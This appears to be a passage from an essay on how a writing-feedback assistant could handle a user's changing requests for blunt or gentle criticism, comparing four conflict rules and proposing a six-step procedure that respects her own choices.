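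Kanwal and Tran haven't tested their proposal on people, and they don't specify the size of each limit. For now, the proposal is most useful as a list of things to measure. For example, the designer could ask writers to predict whether an editor will accept each essay. If writers become more overconfident the longer they use the assistant, the assistant is failing on epistemic integrity, even if they are satisfied with it.

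### Four rules for conflicting answers

Suppose that on Sunday the essayist is well rested, has an editor's rejection in front of her, and asks for blunt comments on everything. On Friday at 11 pm, an hour before a deadline, she asks only for encouragement. The assistant has just found a serious contradiction in her ending.

If the rule is to **follow the latest answer**, the assistant gives the essayist encouragement. This rule is easy to understand and keeps her in charge, and her latest answer is usually based on the most information. But it gives the answers she gives when tired as much weight as those she gives when rested. It also consistently favours her short-term wishes. In a review of research on how preferences change, Kanwal and Tran note that people often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are distant, then switch to the earlier one when it is close. If the essayist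 always wants bluntness on Sundays and comfort on Fridays, when her work is due, this rule will give her comfort at every deadline.

Averaging a user's answers reduces error if they vary around a steady preference, but it works badly after a real change. Suppose she has asked for a bluntness of 2 out of 5 twelve times and then for 4 three times. The average is only 2.4. If each new answer instead gets 30% of the weight, the estimate reaches 3.3 after the three 4s, but a few careless clicks would move it just as quickly. Keswani and colleagues mention some methods that give recent choices more weight and others that tolerate noise, and point out that choosing between them requires knowing why the answers changed. Averaging is also wrong when a user wants different things in different situations. A writer who wants 1 for first drafts and 5 for final ones would get 3 for both.

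**One option is to follow the considered answer.** The assistant gives her blunt comments on Friday because she asked for them on Sunday, when she was rested and informed. Sunday's answer is probably a better guide to what will help the essay. But somebody has to decide which answer was considered, and a designer who thinks serious writers should welcome criticism may dismiss every request for kindness as a lapse. The essayist could have thought hard and concluded that she won't finish anything without encouragement.

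This rule could also be criticized as paternalistic, meaning that it overrides someone's choice for her own good. A defender could reply that the assistant is only holding her to her own judgment. That reply is less convincing because the assistant doesn't know whether she still holds Sunday's judgment. She may have changed her mind or had bad news since then. She is also an adult asking for a particular kind of comment on her own essay, and an evening of encouragement is unlikely to do her much harm. The assistant should not give her a list of faults that she has just declined.

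The assistant can still tell a user who asked for encouragement on her essay that there is a problem. It can ask, "I found one serious problem. Do you want to see it now?", which tells her enough to choose and lets her say no. It can also praise what is good without implying that the essay is finished. If she asks whether the essay is ready to send, the assistant should say no, because her request for encouragement was about tone and didn't permit the assistant to mislead her.

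Kanwal and Tran argue persuasively that no design is neutral, since any screen makes some actions easier than others. But some influences are much easier to resist than others. A default that a user can change with one click leaves her in control in a way that refusing her request does not. So the fact that an assistant will influence her whatever it does doesn't by itself justify trying to influence her for the better.

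**Follow her own rule for conflicts.** On Sunday, the designer could ask what the assistant should do if she later asks for something different. She might write:

> Go by what I ask for on the day. But before I send an essay to anyone, tell me the most serious problem, even if I've asked for encouragement. If I say "not tonight", drop it until morning.

Under this rule, the assistant tells her about the contradiction on Friday even though she has just asked for encouragement. This is much harder to criticise as paternalistic, because she authorised it herself and can stop it with two words. The rule also resolves a conflict that the designer couldn't have settled without knowing her.

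When the essayist sets a rule on Sunday, she is deciding for herself on Friday, when she may face something she didn't foresee. If she can cancel the rule instantly, it won't protect her from temptation, but if she can't cancel it, the assistant may end up lecturing her on the night of a funeral. She should therefore choose how hard it is to cancel, and the rule should expire after a few months unless she renews it. As with any elicited answer, the question may also have shaped the rule. Before she saves it, the designer should show her what it would have done on two or three real evenings.

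Her own rule should take priority when she has one, because only that option of the four uses her judgment about the conflict itself. Many writers won't want to make a rule. For them, the assistant should follow the latest request on tone. An earlier considered answer is a reason for it to ask a question, but never to refuse. Averaging is appropriate only when repeated answers vary without any trend or link to circumstances.

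### A procedure for changed answers

1. Keep the context. The software stores each answer with the date, the stage of the draft, any deadline, the wording of the question and the comments she had recently seen. It also keeps her reason in her own words if she offers one. Without this record, the designer couldn't discover that the essayist asks for encouragement only on deadline nights. She should be able to see and delete the record, since it may reveal more about her than her settings do.

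2. Act on the request for the current draft. If she asks for harsher comments, she gets them straight away. The assistant then asks, "Just for this essay, or from now on?" It changes her standing instructions only if she chooses the second option.

3. Ask again when the answer matters and something may have distorted it. Good times are the morning after a late-night change to her standing instructions, a few weeks after a rejection, and soon after the developer replaces the model. The assistant shows her both answers with their dates and asks which she wants now, without calling either one "considered". The designer decides in advance to ask only once or twice, because asking until she gives the hoped-for answer would be a way of pressuring her.

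4. Look for a condition before picking a winner. If she wants gentle comments on first drafts and blunt ones on final drafts, the assistant saves both preferences with the stage at which each applies. She confirms the condition, since a pattern in a handful of answers may be a coincidence.

5. Discard an answer only because of how she gave it. Good grounds are that the software recorded the wrong click, that she misread the question, that she pressed the same button 20 times in a minute, or that she says she was guessing. An answer doesn't become invalid because it is surprising, or because the designer thinks it is bad for her writing. If the assistant may have influenced her, the designer gives her a mixture of comments for a couple of weeks and then asks again. She follows the existing answer in the meantime.

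6. Leave the choice open if the conflict remains. Some people want two incompatible things and will go on wanting both. The assistant can then start each set of comments with a line such as "One serious problem and three things that work well. Which would you like first?" This costs the essayist one click per draft, and she can ask for a permanent setting whenever she is ready to choose one.
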